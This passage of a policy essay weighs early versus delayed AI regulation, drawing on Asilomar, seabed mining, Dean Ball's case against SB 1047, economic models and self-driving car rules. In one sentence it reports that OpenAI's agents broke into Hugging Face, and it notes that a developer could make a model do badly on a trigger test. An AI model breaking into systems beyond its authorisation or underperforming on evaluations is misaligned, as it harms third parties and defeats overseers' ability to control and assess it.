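It is harder to tell whether the rules would have worked against a real danger. The guidelines relied partly on a weakened strain of *E. coli* that supposedly could not survive outside the laboratory, but it proved hardier than its makers believed. Grace also gives the example of a dangerous organism that escapes about once a month, where better precautions halve the chance of an outbreak. If the organism causes stomach aches, people suffer half as many. If it would destroy civilisation, the precautions delay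 the end by about a month. Rules that make accidents rarer are therefore valuable only if people can survive the accidents and learn from them.

The guidelines had a benefit that did not depend on the danger, which was that they forced scientists rushing in from other fields to learn how to handle microbes. Berg and the geneticist George Church both count better laboratory safety among Asilomar's most important results.

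Asilomar's short time horizon weakens it as a precedent for strong AI more than the false alarm does. Grace looked for signs that the participants were preparing for dangers fifteen or more years away and found none. David Baltimore, one of the organisers, recalled that they spent little time even on dangers five years off, because the experiments that people could already do kept them busy. They also kept germ warfare and the genetic engineering of humans off the agenda. Asilomar is therefore good evidence that people can act sensibly on very little knowledge within a year or two of a new capability, but poor evidence that they can prepare for a capability that nobody has yet.

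The meeting's main idea was to keep altered organisms inside the laboratory. This didn't help with genetically modified crops or microbes that clean up pollution, because people release those on purpose. Marken's *Governance Frameworks for Biotechnologies Beyond Conventional Containment* describes how participants at a later meeting were still looking for a safety framework for such organisms.

### Mining the deep seabed

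The crew of HMS *Challenger* found lumps of metal ore on the ocean floor in 1873. A century later, when companies seemed ready to collect them, governments negotiated the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, which opened for signature in 1982. The convention made the seabed beyond national waters the "common heritage" of humankind and provided for an International Seabed Authority to control mining there.

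The convention also contained detailed economic rules. It capped the amount of nickel that miners could take from the seabed, to protect countries that mined it on land, and it required mining companies to sell their technology to the Authority's own mining enterprise. The United States and several other rich countries refused to sign. In July 1994, before any miner had worked under these rules, governments adopted a second agreement that dropped both of them, and the convention came into force that November. The United States has still not joined. It might have stayed out even without the original rules, but they were among its main reasons for refusing in 1982.

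The Authority then made exploration rules for nodules in 2000, sulphide deposits in 2010 and metal-rich crusts in 2012. These rules have worked in the sense that companies and governments use them. The Authority has issued 31 exploration contracts, according to *Nations Meeting in Jamaica Urged to Maintain Deep-Sea Mining Moratorium* (2026), a press release from the Center for Biological Diversity, a campaign group.

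The Authority still has no rules for mining itself, 32 years after it began. Its Secretary-General, Leticia Carvalho, wanted them finished by the end of 2026, but a session in March ended with large gaps remaining, Eco-Business' *Deep-sea mining rules stall despite mounting urgency* reported. On 24 July the Authority's Council agreed on a roadmap for the remaining work, according to the Institute for China-America Studies.

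The delay has several causes, most of which appear in the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 13–31 July 2026* (2026). Delegates have to put a price on damage to ecosystems that scientists have barely studied. "How can we quantify what we do not yet know?" asked one observer. Delegates also have to set royalties, decide how to divide any profits among all countries, and agree on compensation for countries that mine the same metals on land. They try to do this by consensus in an organisation with more than 170 members, and the 46 countries that now want a moratorium or a pause have little reason to hurry.

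Gaps in data and delays in rulemaking also prolong each other. Many contractors have spent much less on exploration than they planned, and they blame the lack of mining rules. But their surveys are supposed to supply much of the data needed to write those rules.

The 1994 agreement let a country whose company wanted to mine set a two-year deadline for the Authority to finish its rules. Nauru did so in June 2021, but negotiators had still not agreed on the rules when the deadline passed in July 2023.

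Members of the Authority have consistently held that mining must not begin before they adopt the rules, as the Earth Negotiations Bulletin (2026) reported in March. The United States, which is not a member, may soon allow it anyway. In April 2025 President Trump ordered officials to speed up permits under a 1980 American law, and The Metals Company, a Canadian firm, applied for one. Marine Technology News reported on 9 November 2026 that the company expected an answer by mid-December (*The Metals Company Hopes for US Seabed Mining Permit Decision Next Month*).

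Even then, the Authority's principles might still have some force. *The plume carries no flag* (Mathlouthi, 2026) argues that customary international law obliges the United States to prevent pollution and to assess environmental damage before it allows mining, whether or not it belongs to the Authority. Mining stirs up sediment that drifts beyond the licensed area. But a court would have to accept this argument, and somebody would have to enforce the judgment.

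### Why some decisions lasted

People who study such cases tend to recommend clear lines, few parties and easy revision. The decisions in these four histories combined those features in different ways.

| Decision | Clear line? | Few parties? | Easy to revise? | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft certificates and pilot licences (1926) | Yes | No | Standards yes, powers no | Powers lasted, standards changed |
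| 14-day embryo limit (1990) | Yes | Yes | No | Still law, now under pressure |
| Legal definition of an embryo (1990) | It seemed so | Yes | No | Parliament rewrote it in 2008 |
| Containment grades for recombinant DNA (1976) | Partly | Yes | Yes | NIH relaxed them as planned |
| Cap on seabed nickel (1982) | Yes | No | No | Governments dropped it in 1994 |

A clear line was not enough. The nickel cap was a precise formula, but it rested on a forecast about metal markets and mining companies. The 14-day limit rested on established embryology and a moral judgement, neither of which a new technique could prove wrong. The ban on blinding lasers has a similar basis. The definition of an embryo looked like plain biology, but it assumed that people would keep making embryos the only way they then could.

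The number of parties mattered most when they had to agree to a rule or obey it. In 1975 the scientists involved were a small group who knew one another, and nearly all depended on the same funder. Companies followed the NIH guidelines voluntarily, and more strictly than most universities did. At the Seabed Authority, a few dozen countries can delay a rule, and one powerful outsider can disregard it.

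Rules should be easy to change when they depend on facts, but not when they serve as promises. The NIH set precautions far too strict for the actual danger, but it could loosen them without a new law. The 14-day limit was partly meant to reassure people that scientists would not move it whenever they wished, and it would not have done so if a licensing authority could extend it by a vote.

The effect of delay also depends on what people may do before the rules are written. Members of the Seabed Authority may not mine until the rules are ready, so delay has protected the seabed, at some cost to the companies. In most countries a developer may release an AI model unless a rule forbids it, so an AI policy body that took 32 years to write its rules would in effect permit everything in the meantime.

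### How far the four cases reach

These cases prove that early work is possible, but not that it is usual, since they are well known partly because something came of them. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Case studies of self-governance to reduce technology risk* looked for episodes in which private actors, such as scientists or companies, restrained a risky technology largely without government. It called them rare and found six that somewhat resembled AI. AI Impacts has searched for people who acted long before a danger arrived. One was the physicist Leo Szilárd, who patented the nuclear chain reaction. By 1934 he foresaw its use in explosives, and by 1936 he had persuaded the British government to keep the patent secret. In 1939 he also asked other physicists to withhold their results on fission, but a French group published anyway.

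AI is moving much faster than any of the four technologies did. Passenger jets came 26 years after the Air Commerce Act, and embryo research took just as long to approach the limit set in the 1990 act. The time horizons METR measures for AI models double in under four months. Reviews every few years were frequent enough for embryo research, but several generations of AI models would come out between them. Still, a new body doesn't have to take two years to start work. The aviation regulator took seven months, and Britain's embryo authority was issuing licences within a year of the 1990 act.

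The number of developers is harder to allow for. Competing companies in several countries build frontier models, mostly with private money, and anyone with suitable computers can run a model once its weights are public. The astronomer Martin Rees, whom Grace cites, suspects that competition and commercial pressure would make a voluntary agreement like Asilomar's harder to reach today. Berg thought scientists should find common cause with the public before commercial interests become involved, which in AI happened years ago. The NIH paid for most recombinant DNA research, but no agency pays for most frontier AI research, so a policy body would need a law to have the same power over developers.

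## The argument that early rules do harm, weighed against delay

A law that gives a policy body power over developers can also do harm. People who would rather wait warn that it may aim at the wrong target, use the wrong tool, lock in a bad design, protect companies that are already large, or keep useful products off the market.

### Wrong targets and wrong tools

In early 2021 the European Commission proposed the AI Act, a general law on AI for the European Union. Bryan and Teodoridis (2024) point out in *Balancing market innovation incentives and regulation in AI* that the proposal, at more than 100 pages, never used the words "large language model", "transformer" or "generative". ChatGPT came out the following year. American laws of the period had narrow aims. A 2018 California law covers bots that sell things or campaign in elections without disclosing that they are bots, and a 2019 Illinois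 law requires consent before AI evaluates a first-round job interview.

In *A Moving Target*, the policy writer Anton Leicht describes two corrections to the AI Act. He writes that its drafters aimed mainly at AI already deployed for particular uses. When general-purpose models became dominant, legislators added late provisions for them, including thresholds of computing power and duties before release. Developers soon found that a finished model gave better answers if it computed for longer before replying. This made the computing power used in training a poorer guide to a model's abilities, and officials had to adjust the rules again through a code of practice.

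This is good evidence that legislators cannot predict the next technique, but weaker evidence that they should have done nothing, because they made the first correction before the act became law and the second without amending the act. Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen (2025), in *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance*, note that the act will be difficult to amend, but officials can change parts of it through standards, codes and secondary legislation. They add that it is unclear what information would lead the EU to make such a change.

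Dean Ball, an AI policy analyst and the main staff writer of the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, objects to regulating models based on the computing power used to train them. He raised this objection to SB 1047, a 2024 California bill meant to prevent catastrophes caused by frontier models. The bill picked out models whose training took more than about 10^26 calculations. Ball would instead pick out companies by how much they spend on research and development. Companies already track this spending carefully because it is tax-deductible, and if anything they tend to overstate it. Ball's model is bank supervision, in which examiners look at how a firm conducts its business instead of approving each product (Wiblin 2025, *Dean Ball on how AI is a huge deal*).

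A policy body could adopt Ball's method today, so his objection is to a particular rule. Bryan and Teodoridis describe a worse mistake. They see growing evidence that more complex models may be easier to align and interpret. If so, a limit on model size meant to improve safety would stop developers from building the safer models.

### Lock-in, incumbents and lost benefits

Bryan and Teodoridis take their example of lock-in from nuclear power. In the 1950s engineers were working on dozens of types of reactor. By 1962 the US Atomic Energy Commission accepted applications only for "proven reactor concepts", and its safety rules increasingly favoured the same designs. Light-water reactors came to dominate the industry worldwide, although experts at the time did not consider them the most promising type for safety or efficiency. Engineers are only now returning to some of the alternatives, such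 as molten-salt reactors.

The regulators probably don't deserve all the blame, because an important early customer can lock in a technology as firmly as an early rule can. The US Navy had already chosen light-water reactors for its submarines and paid for much of their early development, so the design had a long lead before 1962.

Rules also tend to cost small companies more relative to their size. A $2 million test could put a start-up out of business but would be a minor expense for a developer that spends billions on a model. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, warn of high compliance costs and of regulatory capture, in which dominant firms shape the rules in their own favour. Ball expects other interests to capture a central AI regulator too, such as occupations that want to keep AI out of their work, and he cites laws that block AI mental health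 services. Legislators can reduce the burden on small firms by exempting them. When Ball wrote against SB 1047, the bill would not have applied to any model then available to the public.

Lost benefits are the hardest harm to observe, because nobody can count products that were never made. *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (Gans, 2024) cites a finding by Galasso and Luo that patents on medical implants fell by 35% after it seemed that courts might extend product liability to more companies. The fall came from uncertainty about lawsuits, not from an agency's rule, so relying on courts instead of a policy body, as Hanson would, also risks losing benefits.

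### Ball's case against SB 1047

Ball published his main argument about timing in his newsletter in 2024. Hyperdimensional's *The Timing of AI Regulation* accepts that models might become dangerous soon, but holds that there would still be time to write a law once they did. To think otherwise, Ball wrote, the bill's supporters must believe three things at once:

1. Models will jump from doing little harm to causing catastrophes, such as damage of $500 million.
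2. Nobody will control those models properly.
3. Governments will stay indifferent while this happens, probably over 6 to 18 months.

Ball found the sudden jump believable. The damage from a cyberattack depends more on the size and value of the target than on the attacker's skill, so a model barely good enough to break in could cause huge losses.

He thought poor control much less likely, because a developer that keeps its weights private can watch how people use a model and cut off those who abuse it. A company would have to be fanatical to publish the weights of a plainly dangerous model while its investors and the public were watching. Terrorists or a hostile government might build such a model themselves, but the threat of a lawsuit from California's attorney general would not deter them.

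He rejected the idea that governments would be indifferent to AI. During the pandemic, the US government took control of much of daily life within weeks. He wrote that if AI frightened the government, it could seize every frontier laboratory and everything in it under the Defense Production Act, a law that gives the president wide powers over industry.

Events in 2026 gave this argument mixed support. Anthropic kept its Mythos model from the public, as Ball would have expected, and the US government acted quickly in June when it blocked foreigners from using two of the company's models. But in July OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, so a leading developer with private weights failed to control its own system.

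A government can also act quickly but badly. Ball's two examples, pandemic restrictions and the seizure of whole companies, are among the bluntest measures it has. If frightened officials are likely to use them, having trained staff and working tests already in place would probably reduce the damage, which is a reason to set up a policy body early.

Ball also asks too much of his opponents, who do not have to be sure of all three beliefs. Suppose someone sees a 50% chance of the jump, a 50% chance of poor control if the jump happens, and a 40% chance of slow governments if both happen. The chance of all three is then 10%. Ball is right that this is much lower than any of the separate figures. Whether it is low enough to ignore depends on how bad the catastrophe would be and how much harm the law would do.

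### Ball's later argument about lock-in

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 shortly before Rozenshtein, Frazier and colleagues (2024) discussed the bill with Ball in October. In September 2025 Ball said on the podcast of the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours that waiting had done little harm, because no catastrophe had happened that SB 1047 would have prevented. California had meanwhile written a milder successor, SB 53, which he supported and which was far less controversial.

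One year without a disaster is weak evidence about the risk of a rare one, since a disaster with a 10% chance of happening each year doesn't happen in nine years out of ten. A prominent opponent of the first bill came to support the second, which is better evidence for waiting.

Ball had changed his mind partly because of o1-preview, an OpenAI model that reasons at length before it answers. It appeared within about a month of SB 1047's last amendments. He quickly concluded that AI with superhuman ability in programming or mathematics was in sight.

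Ball's main worry in the interview was that "regulation invites path dependency", meaning that early choices narrow later ones. He gave the example of open models, whose weights anyone can download. If a few AI companies become enormously powerful, open models may be one of the best checks on them, and a safety law written too early could eliminate that check. He added that open models might also turn out to be a terrible idea, and he didn't want a law to settle the question before anyone knew.

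Ball was equally unsure how future models will learn new skills. Developers might give a model a very large working memory, in which case current oversight methods would need little change. Or they might build a model that continually rewrites its own weights as it works. A test before release would then be a much poorer guide to the model people were using a month later. Ball also expects AI to change government itself, and asked why anyone would stretch ageing institutions to cover a technology that will soon transform them.

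Ball makes exceptions for some early measures. Mathematicians have good reason to think a large quantum computer could break today's encryption, so governments and companies are right to adopt new encryption before one exists. He would also act early on biosecurity, cybersecurity, transparency and whistleblower protection. Leicht makes similar exceptions, although he thinks nobody yet knows enough to regulate AI comprehensively. So even these two sceptics leave a policy body several things to do before strong AI exists.

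### What delay makes permanent

Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Ball, answered that a government that waits until the danger is clear may act too late. He also doubted that a better moment would come, since AI will keep changing for the foreseeable future. A legislature that starts early can at least see how its rules work in practice and improve them each year.

Delay also entrenches whatever the law permits, as the Collingridge dilemma implies, because companies and customers come to depend on it and then have reason to oppose a later rule. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) gives the example of language models in secondary schools. Once pupils and teachers rely on them, it may be impossible to take them away, even if it becomes clear that they harm learning. Ball's example of open models is also a reason against delay, since nobody can recall published weights.

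Kolt and colleagues argue that where harm spreads, the case for acting may weaken with time. They compare AI to a pandemic. Officials who close a border in the first days may stop the disease, even though they know very little about it. If they wait until they know more, the disease may be everywhere and closing the border will achieve little. If cases double every three days, a twelve-day delay means sixteen times as many cases.

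The comparison suits some AI risks better than others. A flaw in one widely used model can appear in thousands of products at once, and an automated trading tool can spread losses through a market before anyone understands them. A biased hiring program causes harm at one employer after another, which leaves more time to study it. Kolt and colleagues themselves say the danger depends on how closely an AI system is connected to others.

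Holden Karnofsky, a former visiting scholar at the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign policy institute, replies to people who want to wait for better science. Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, estimates that the science of AI risk could easily take decades to mature. He would have developers and governments do what technology companies do with products, which is to release an early version, watch what goes wrong and revise it. Several developers have already published safety policies marked as preliminary. (Karnofsky discloses that he is married to Anthropic's president and has a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI.)

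He admits this is much harder for governments. Every change to a law means another political fight, and an agency is difficult to abolish. He therefore suggests institutes with good staff and few powers, and says legislators could strengthen the institutes later if they earn it.

Legislators can also give a rule a review date, or an expiry date that forces them to decide whether to renew it. The NIH's guidelines on recombinant DNA show that frequent revision can work. But a rule that is easy to revise is usually also easy to abolish. President Biden's 2023 order on AI required developers to report on their most powerful models. Any president could amend the order without Congress, and President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

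Another way to avoid early mistakes is to pass a law now that takes effect only when a trigger is met. Leicht thinks this works better in theory than in practice. If the trigger is vague, companies cannot tell when the law will apply to them. If it is precise, a developer can make its model do badly on the test. Politicians also get little credit for a law that does nothing for years. Yet Leicht doubts that governments can wait for visible effects on jobs or growth, because a new technique might change what models can do almost overnight.

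### What the economic models assume

Economists have modelled when a government should slow down a technology that might prove harmful. They reach opposite conclusions, mostly because they make different assumptions about how people discover the harm.

Acemoglu and Lensman assume that people learn by waiting. In their model every sector of the economy starts with an old technology and can switch to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may lead to a disaster. If it does, some of the sectors that have switched cannot switch back, and the damage is proportional to how good the technology has become. Each year without a disaster makes people more confident, however many or few sectors have switched. Put simply, a sector should switch when

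G > μ × λ × η × S

where G is the extra output it would gain now, μ is the current probability that the technology is disastrous, λ is the yearly rate at which the disaster would strike if so, η is the chance that the sector could not switch back, and S is everything it would then lose.

In the paper's numerical example, μ starts at 20%, a disaster would take 20 years on average to arrive, and η is one half. Under the paper's learning rule, μ falls to about 8% after 20 years without a disaster and about 3% after 40. Sectors should therefore switch to the new technology slowly at first and faster later. If the new technology improves by 2.6% a year, against 2% for the old one, the switch should be spread over about 40 years. If it improves by 3.8% a year, the switch should be spread over almost 60, because the possible damage also grows faster.

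These figures are easy to misuse because the new technology in the example starts out only as good as the old one, so society loses little by waiting. It would lose more if the technology were already much better. Acemoglu and Lensman caution that their conclusions depend on their assumptions. More generally, they find that companies switch too early when they bear only part of the damage. A government can improve on this by keeping the technology out of the most dangerous sectors until it has proved reasonably safe in the others.

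Gans assumes that people learn about harm only by using the technology, and that they learn faster the more they use it. To illustrate his two-period model with invented numbers, suppose that full use of the technology brings a benefit of 1 in each period, and that there is a 40% chance that it also does damage of 3. The second period counts for 0.9 as much as the first. Adopting the technology everywhere brings an expected loss of 0.2 in the first period, since 1 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.2. But by the end of that period everyone knows whether it is harmful, and they can drop it if it is. The second period is then worth 0.9 × 0.6 × 1 = 0.54, so full adoption has an expected net benefit of 0.34. If nobody can reverse the adoption, the best choice with these numbers is not to adopt at all.

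Both kinds of learning happen with AI. Testers can measure whether a model is able to break into computers without releasing it, but nobody can find out in a laboratory what ten years of chatbots will do to schools. The argument for delay is therefore stronger for dangerous abilities than for slow social effects, provided that somebody uses the time to test. Acemoglu and Lensman assume that knowledge grows by itself over time, but real testers need money and access to models, which a policy body could supply. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) addresses the related problem that nobody knows in advance how productive safety research will be.

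In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) combine learning by use with learning by waiting. They recommend that the regulator cap how far a company may scale up a technology in each period and adjust the cap as evidence comes in. They prove that this policy gives the best guaranteed result when the regulator does not know how the company learns or exactly what it wants. The proof assumes a regulator that can measure the technology's scale and enforce the cap, so someone has to build that institution first.

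Guerreiro and colleagues model a developer who is more optimistic than the regulator about the harm, and a regulator who cannot tell how optimistic the developer is. Making developers pay for the harm afterwards fails, because an optimist does not expect to pay much. A tax in advance that depends on the developer's beliefs also fails, because developers would pretend to be more worried than they are to lower their tax. A two-stage rule works better. When the harm is very uncertain, the regulator allows a trial on a limited number of users and then approves or withdraws the product, but when uncertainty is low, the company can release it at once. They see Anthropic's restricted release of Mythos as a trial of this kind, though the company chose it voluntarily.

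The result depends on judging every outcome by the regulator's own beliefs. Opponents of early rules would dispute this assumption, because it means the model cannot represent a regulator who is badly wrong about the danger. The model also assumes that a company can withdraw a product. If release is irreversible, a trial on users has no value in the model, and the regulator can only permit or forbid it.

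Economists also revise their advice. In an earlier version of their paper, Rebelo, Teles and Guerreiro (2023) recommended mandatory testing together with liability for harm. A legislature that had enacted this recommendation would now have a law based on advice they have since revised.

### A worked example

The main considerations on both sides fit into one inequality. It is worth acting now if

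p × e × H > C + q × (1 − r) × L

where

- p is the chance that a serious harm comes before a late body would be working;
- e is the share of that harm an early body would prevent;
- H is the size of the harm;
- C is the cost of the early body;
- q is the chance that its rule turns out wrong;
- L is the cost of a wrong rule, including lost products and lock-in;
- r is the share of L that revising the rule would save.

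Suppose, for illustration, that p = 0.1, e = 0.2, H = 100, C = 0.5, q = 0.5 and L = 6. Acting early then prevents an expected harm of 0.1 × 0.2 × 100 = 2. If nobody can revise the rule, r = 0 and the cost is 0.5 + 0.5 × 6 = 3.5, so it is better to wait. If revision would save 60% of the loss, r = 0.6 and the cost falls to 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.4 × 6 = 1.7, so it is better to act. With the danger unchanged, the better choice switches from waiting to acting at r = 0.5.

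The table adds two cases. One is a body that only collects reports, which prevents somewhat less harm but can do little damage. The other is a ban on open models, evaluated under Ball's assumption that losing them could itself be a disaster.

| Early decision | e | L | r | Harm prevented | Cost | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule that nobody can revise | 0.2 | 6 | 0 | 2 | 3.5 | Wait |
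| Same rule, easy to revise | 0.2 | 6 | 0.6 | 2 | 1.7 | Act |
| Reporting duty only | 0.15 | 1 | 0 | 1.5 | 1 | Act |
| Ban on open models | 0.2 | 40 | 0.6 | 2 | 8.5 | Wait |

Someone who shares Ball's fear of lock-in will set L high and r low, while someone who agrees with Kolt and colleagues will stress that e shrinks as the harm spreads. Nobody has measured any of these quantities for AI, so the inequality cannot settle the dispute, but it shows which facts would. It also shows why sceptics can support transparency rules and still oppose thresholds, because a useless reporting duty wastes some time and paper, whereas a mistaken ban can change the whole industry.

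The inequality leaves out the mistakes a late body would also make, so q should count only the errors that waiting would have avoided. It also leaves out the dependence between r and e. Biden's order, for example, was about as easy to revise as a rule can be, and it no longer prevents anything.

### How much changes during the delay

The chance p also depends on how long a late body would take to start work. METR's time horizons, which measure the length of task that models can complete, are doubling about every 3.6 months. If that trend holds, horizons would grow about threefold in 6 months and 32-fold in 18 months, the two ends of Ball's window for governments to react. Over an 18-month delay, a 27-hour horizon would grow to 864 hours, or about five months of full-time work.

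The calculation counts against Ball's assurance that there will be time to act once the danger is plain, although a model that can work 32 times as long is not necessarily 32 times as dangerous. His own experience also counts against that assurance. He saw the evidence that changed his mind in the autumn of 2024, and SB 53 was finalized about a year later, even though the politics were unusually calm.

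The same figures are also evidence against detailed early rules. If a legislature spent 18 months on a law tailored to present models, time horizons would have doubled five times by the day it took effect. Even with a review every three years, they would double ten times between versions of the rule, roughly a thousandfold increase. The standards body that Hassabis proposes would update its tests every quarter, in which time horizons would not quite double.

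## Self-driving cars and drones

The harm an early rule does depends largely on whether lawmakers can revise it. Self-driving cars provide the longest record of lawmakers trying to revise early rules. American states began writing laws for these cars in 2011, when even the best of them needed a person ready to take the wheel. Road authorities did nearly all of this work, and aviation authorities did the same for drones.

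### Nevada's first definition

Nevada passed the first American law on self-driving cars in June 2011, after lobbying by Google. The law defined an autonomous vehicle as one that used artificial intelligence, sensors and GPS to drive itself without a person's active intervention. It defined artificial intelligence as the use of computers to make a machine "duplicate or mimic the behavior of human beings" (*Nevada Revised Statutes* 482A.020, 2011).

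*Chapter 482A* of the Nevada Revised Statutes (2011) provided for a special endorsement on the driving licence of anyone who operated an autonomous vehicle. Some luxury cars of the time could already park themselves and keep their distance from the car in front, which is mimicking human behaviour in a fairly plain sense. Read broadly, the law could have applied to people who had simply bought one of these cars.

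Nevada's motor vehicle department narrowed the definition in its first regulation, which took effect in March 2012. The regulation, posted on the Nevada Legislature site, excludes emergency braking, parking assistance, adaptive cruise control and similar aids, unless the car can also do all the mechanical work of driving. In 2013 legislators replaced the original definition. The new one, in the Nevada Revised Statutes (2014), covers technology that can drive a car "without the active control or monitoring of a human operator". The Nevada Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 69* (2017) rewrote the law again and let licensed companies carry passengers in fully autonomous vehicles. The current law, in the Nevada Revised Statutes (2024), borrows its definition of an automated driving system from SAE International, an engineers' association. On SAE's scale, a Level 2 car steers and brakes but a person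 must watch the road, and a Level 4 car needs no driver within a limited area.

Nevada's mistake did little damage. The department had already fixed the law's worst flaws by regulation when Google received the first test licence under it in May 2012.

### Testing on public roads

California began requiring permits to test self-driving cars in 2014. A company had to train its test drivers, report crashes and show that it could pay $5 million in damages. In December 2016 Uber started picking up passengers in San Francisco without a permit, which would have cost $150. It argued that its cars weren't autonomous under state law because an employee was always watching. Within a week California cancelled the registrations of 16 cars, and Uber trucked them to Arizona, where the governor had invited self-driving car companies and did not require a permit.

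On 18 March 2018 one of Uber's self-driving cars killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road at night in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents but cannot make rules, found that the car's sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software kept changing its classification of her, and its designers had not allowed for pedestrians outside crossings. The employee behind the wheel had been streaming a television show on her phone. The board criticised Uber's safety management and Arizona's lack of oversight.

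The comparison between California and Arizona is imperfect, because Uber got a California permit in 2017 and the same software could have killed someone there. But California's regulators knew who was testing and on what terms. Arizona's governor had no permit to withdraw, and he suspended Uber's tests by letter eight days after the death.

The board then recommended requiring developers to submit safety assessments to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety agency. Submission is still voluntary. By March 2026, 33 companies had submitted one since 2017, and 24 of the assessments were public, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Safety Considerations for Automated Passenger Vehicles* (2026).

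### Who counts as the driver

Prosecutors decided in 2019 that Uber was not criminally liable for Herzberg's death. They charged the employee, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. NHTSA's 2016 opinion that software could count as a car's driver did not help her, because it concerned only the wording of federal vehicle standards.

In September 2025, police in San Bruno, California, stopped a driverless taxi belonging to Waymo, Google's sister company, after it made an illegal U-turn, but they had no driver to ticket. A 2024 California law lets officers send a notice to the manufacturer instead, but it did not take effect until July 2026.

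Britain has the most complete law on self-driving cars, the Automated Vehicles Act 2024. Before a car may drive itself, a company, called the "authorised self-driving entity", must take legal responsibility for how it drives. While the system is on, the person in the driving seat is a "user-in-charge", who can't be prosecuted for speeding or careless driving but is still responsible for things like insurance. A licensed operator oversees cars that have no user-in-charge. The act also requires self-driving cars to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and makes it a crime to market driver assistance as self-driving.

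Parliament passed the act before anyone in Britain could buy a car that legally drove itself. It built on a legal review that began in 2018 and needed no forecast of how the software would work. Working out the detail has been slow. In 2025 the government said it planned to bring the whole act into force in the second half of 2027, more than three years after Parliament passed it.

### Who pays

Britain decided even earlier how to compensate crash victims. Under a 2018 law, if a car causes a crash while driving itself, its insurer pays the victim, then recovers the money from whoever was at fault. The victim does not have to prove that the software was defective.

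American states mostly rely on ordinary liability law, which Robin Hanson would also use for AI. It can produce large awards, but slowly. In August 2025 a Miami jury ordered Tesla to pay about $243 million over an April 2019 crash in which a car using its Autopilot system, a Level 2 aid, killed a young woman. Tesla had replaced the software many times in those six years, so the verdict could do little to make the 2019 version safer, although the size of the award may influence later versions.

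### What companies must report

In June 2021 NHTSA ordered manufacturers and operators to report certain crashes involving automated driving or Level 2 driver assistance. A crash qualifies if the system was on at any time in the 30 seconds before it. This trigger is sensible because the company has to report before anyone has worked out whether the software was to blame, and cannot avoid reporting by switching the system off just before impact.

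NHTSA has amended the order three times. Walters and Watkins (2023) explain in *NHTSA Amends Standing General Order on Reporting ADS- and ADAS-Involved Crashes* that the 2023 version revised the definition of "engaged" and introduced a five-day deadline for reporting less serious crashes. The 2025 version dropped the reporting requirement for some crashes in which a Level 2 car was towed away but nobody was badly hurt and no airbag went off. Consumer Reports objected in *Transportation Department Keeps in Place Vital Car Crash Reporting Program* that the agency should have strengthened the programme instead.

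The first figures, published in June 2022, were easy to misread. Tesla accounted for 273 of the 392 reported crashes involving Level 2 systems. It had many such cars on the road, and they sent crash data to the company automatically, while several rivals often learned of a crash only if a customer complained. The order also does not require companies to report miles driven, so nobody can calculate a crash rate from the reports alone.

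Crash reports have still been useful. In October 2024, four reports of Tesla crashes in sun glare, fog or dust led NHTSA to investigate about 2.4 million cars. NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* lists this kind of response among its purposes. So far the data have supported investigations and research more than new federal rules. The agency plans to replace the order with a permanent regulation but had not published a proposal by March 2026.

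### California and Cruise

Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, ran driverless taxis in San Francisco. In August 2023 California's utilities commission allowed it to charge fares throughout the city at all hours, although the fire department had complained that driverless cars had gotten in its way dozens of times. A week later a Cruise taxi collided with a fire engine, and the state's Department of Motor Vehicles asked the company to halve its fleet.

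On the night of 2 October, a car with a human driver hit a woman crossing the street and threw her into the path of a Cruise taxi. The taxi hit her and stopped, but its software mistook the collision for a side impact, so the taxi tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet. The department suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October. Its main reasons were that the cars were unsafe and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. The department said it learned of the dragging only later, from another agency.

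Lawyers hired by Cruise concluded that its staff had tried to play the whole video to officials over a poor internet connection and had not mentioned the dragging aloud. In 2024 Cruise paid NHTSA $1.5 million over incomplete reports. It also paid $500,000 to settle a criminal case over a false report. General Motors stopped funding the taxi business that December.

California could act within three weeks because regulations it had adopted in 2018 let it suspend a permit at once. Its judgement had been less impressive when it approved the expansion less than two months before the crash. The case also shows that a reporting duty depends heavily on the company's honesty unless inspectors can get the raw recordings themselves.

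Regulators took longer to write a rule in response to the fire department's complaint. The Eno Center for Transportation's *Autonomous Vehicles Regulatory Landscape Update* reports that in April 2026 California strengthened its requirements for dealing with emergency crews. That July, NHTSA wrote to developers calling for improvements, and a member of Congress introduced a bill that would require the agency to set minimum standards.

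### Federal rules in late 2026

The Congressional Research Service found that NHTSA started eleven rulemakings on automated driving between 2018 and March 2026 and finished one. That rule, from 2022, adapts crash-protection standards to vehicles without ordinary controls. Other federal standards are still written for vehicles with a human driver. The agency has proposed changes to several, including those for brakes and windscreen wipers.

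Until those changes are final, a company that wants to leave out the steering wheel or pedals needs an exemption. Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, got one on 30 July 2026. It covers up to 2,500 vehicles a year for two years, according to NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Cuts Red Tape to Safely Fast-Track Automated Vehicle Innovation*. In September Techdirt reported that NHTSA was investigating Tesla for putting its Cybercab on the streets of Austin without going through this process.

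None of these standards measures how well the software drives. Work on that has only begun, with a $5 million consortium that will spend three years gathering data and helping to develop performance standards. *The Road Ahead for Driverless Vehicles* (Fischer, 2026) notes that NHTSA is also preparing an advance notice, the earliest formal step towards a rule. The Department of Transportation's national strategy, released on 3 September, imposes no new duties. One reason for the delay is that American law requires vehicle standards to be objective, so that any competent tester gets the same result. An objective test is easier to write for a brake than for software that may encounter almost anything on the road.

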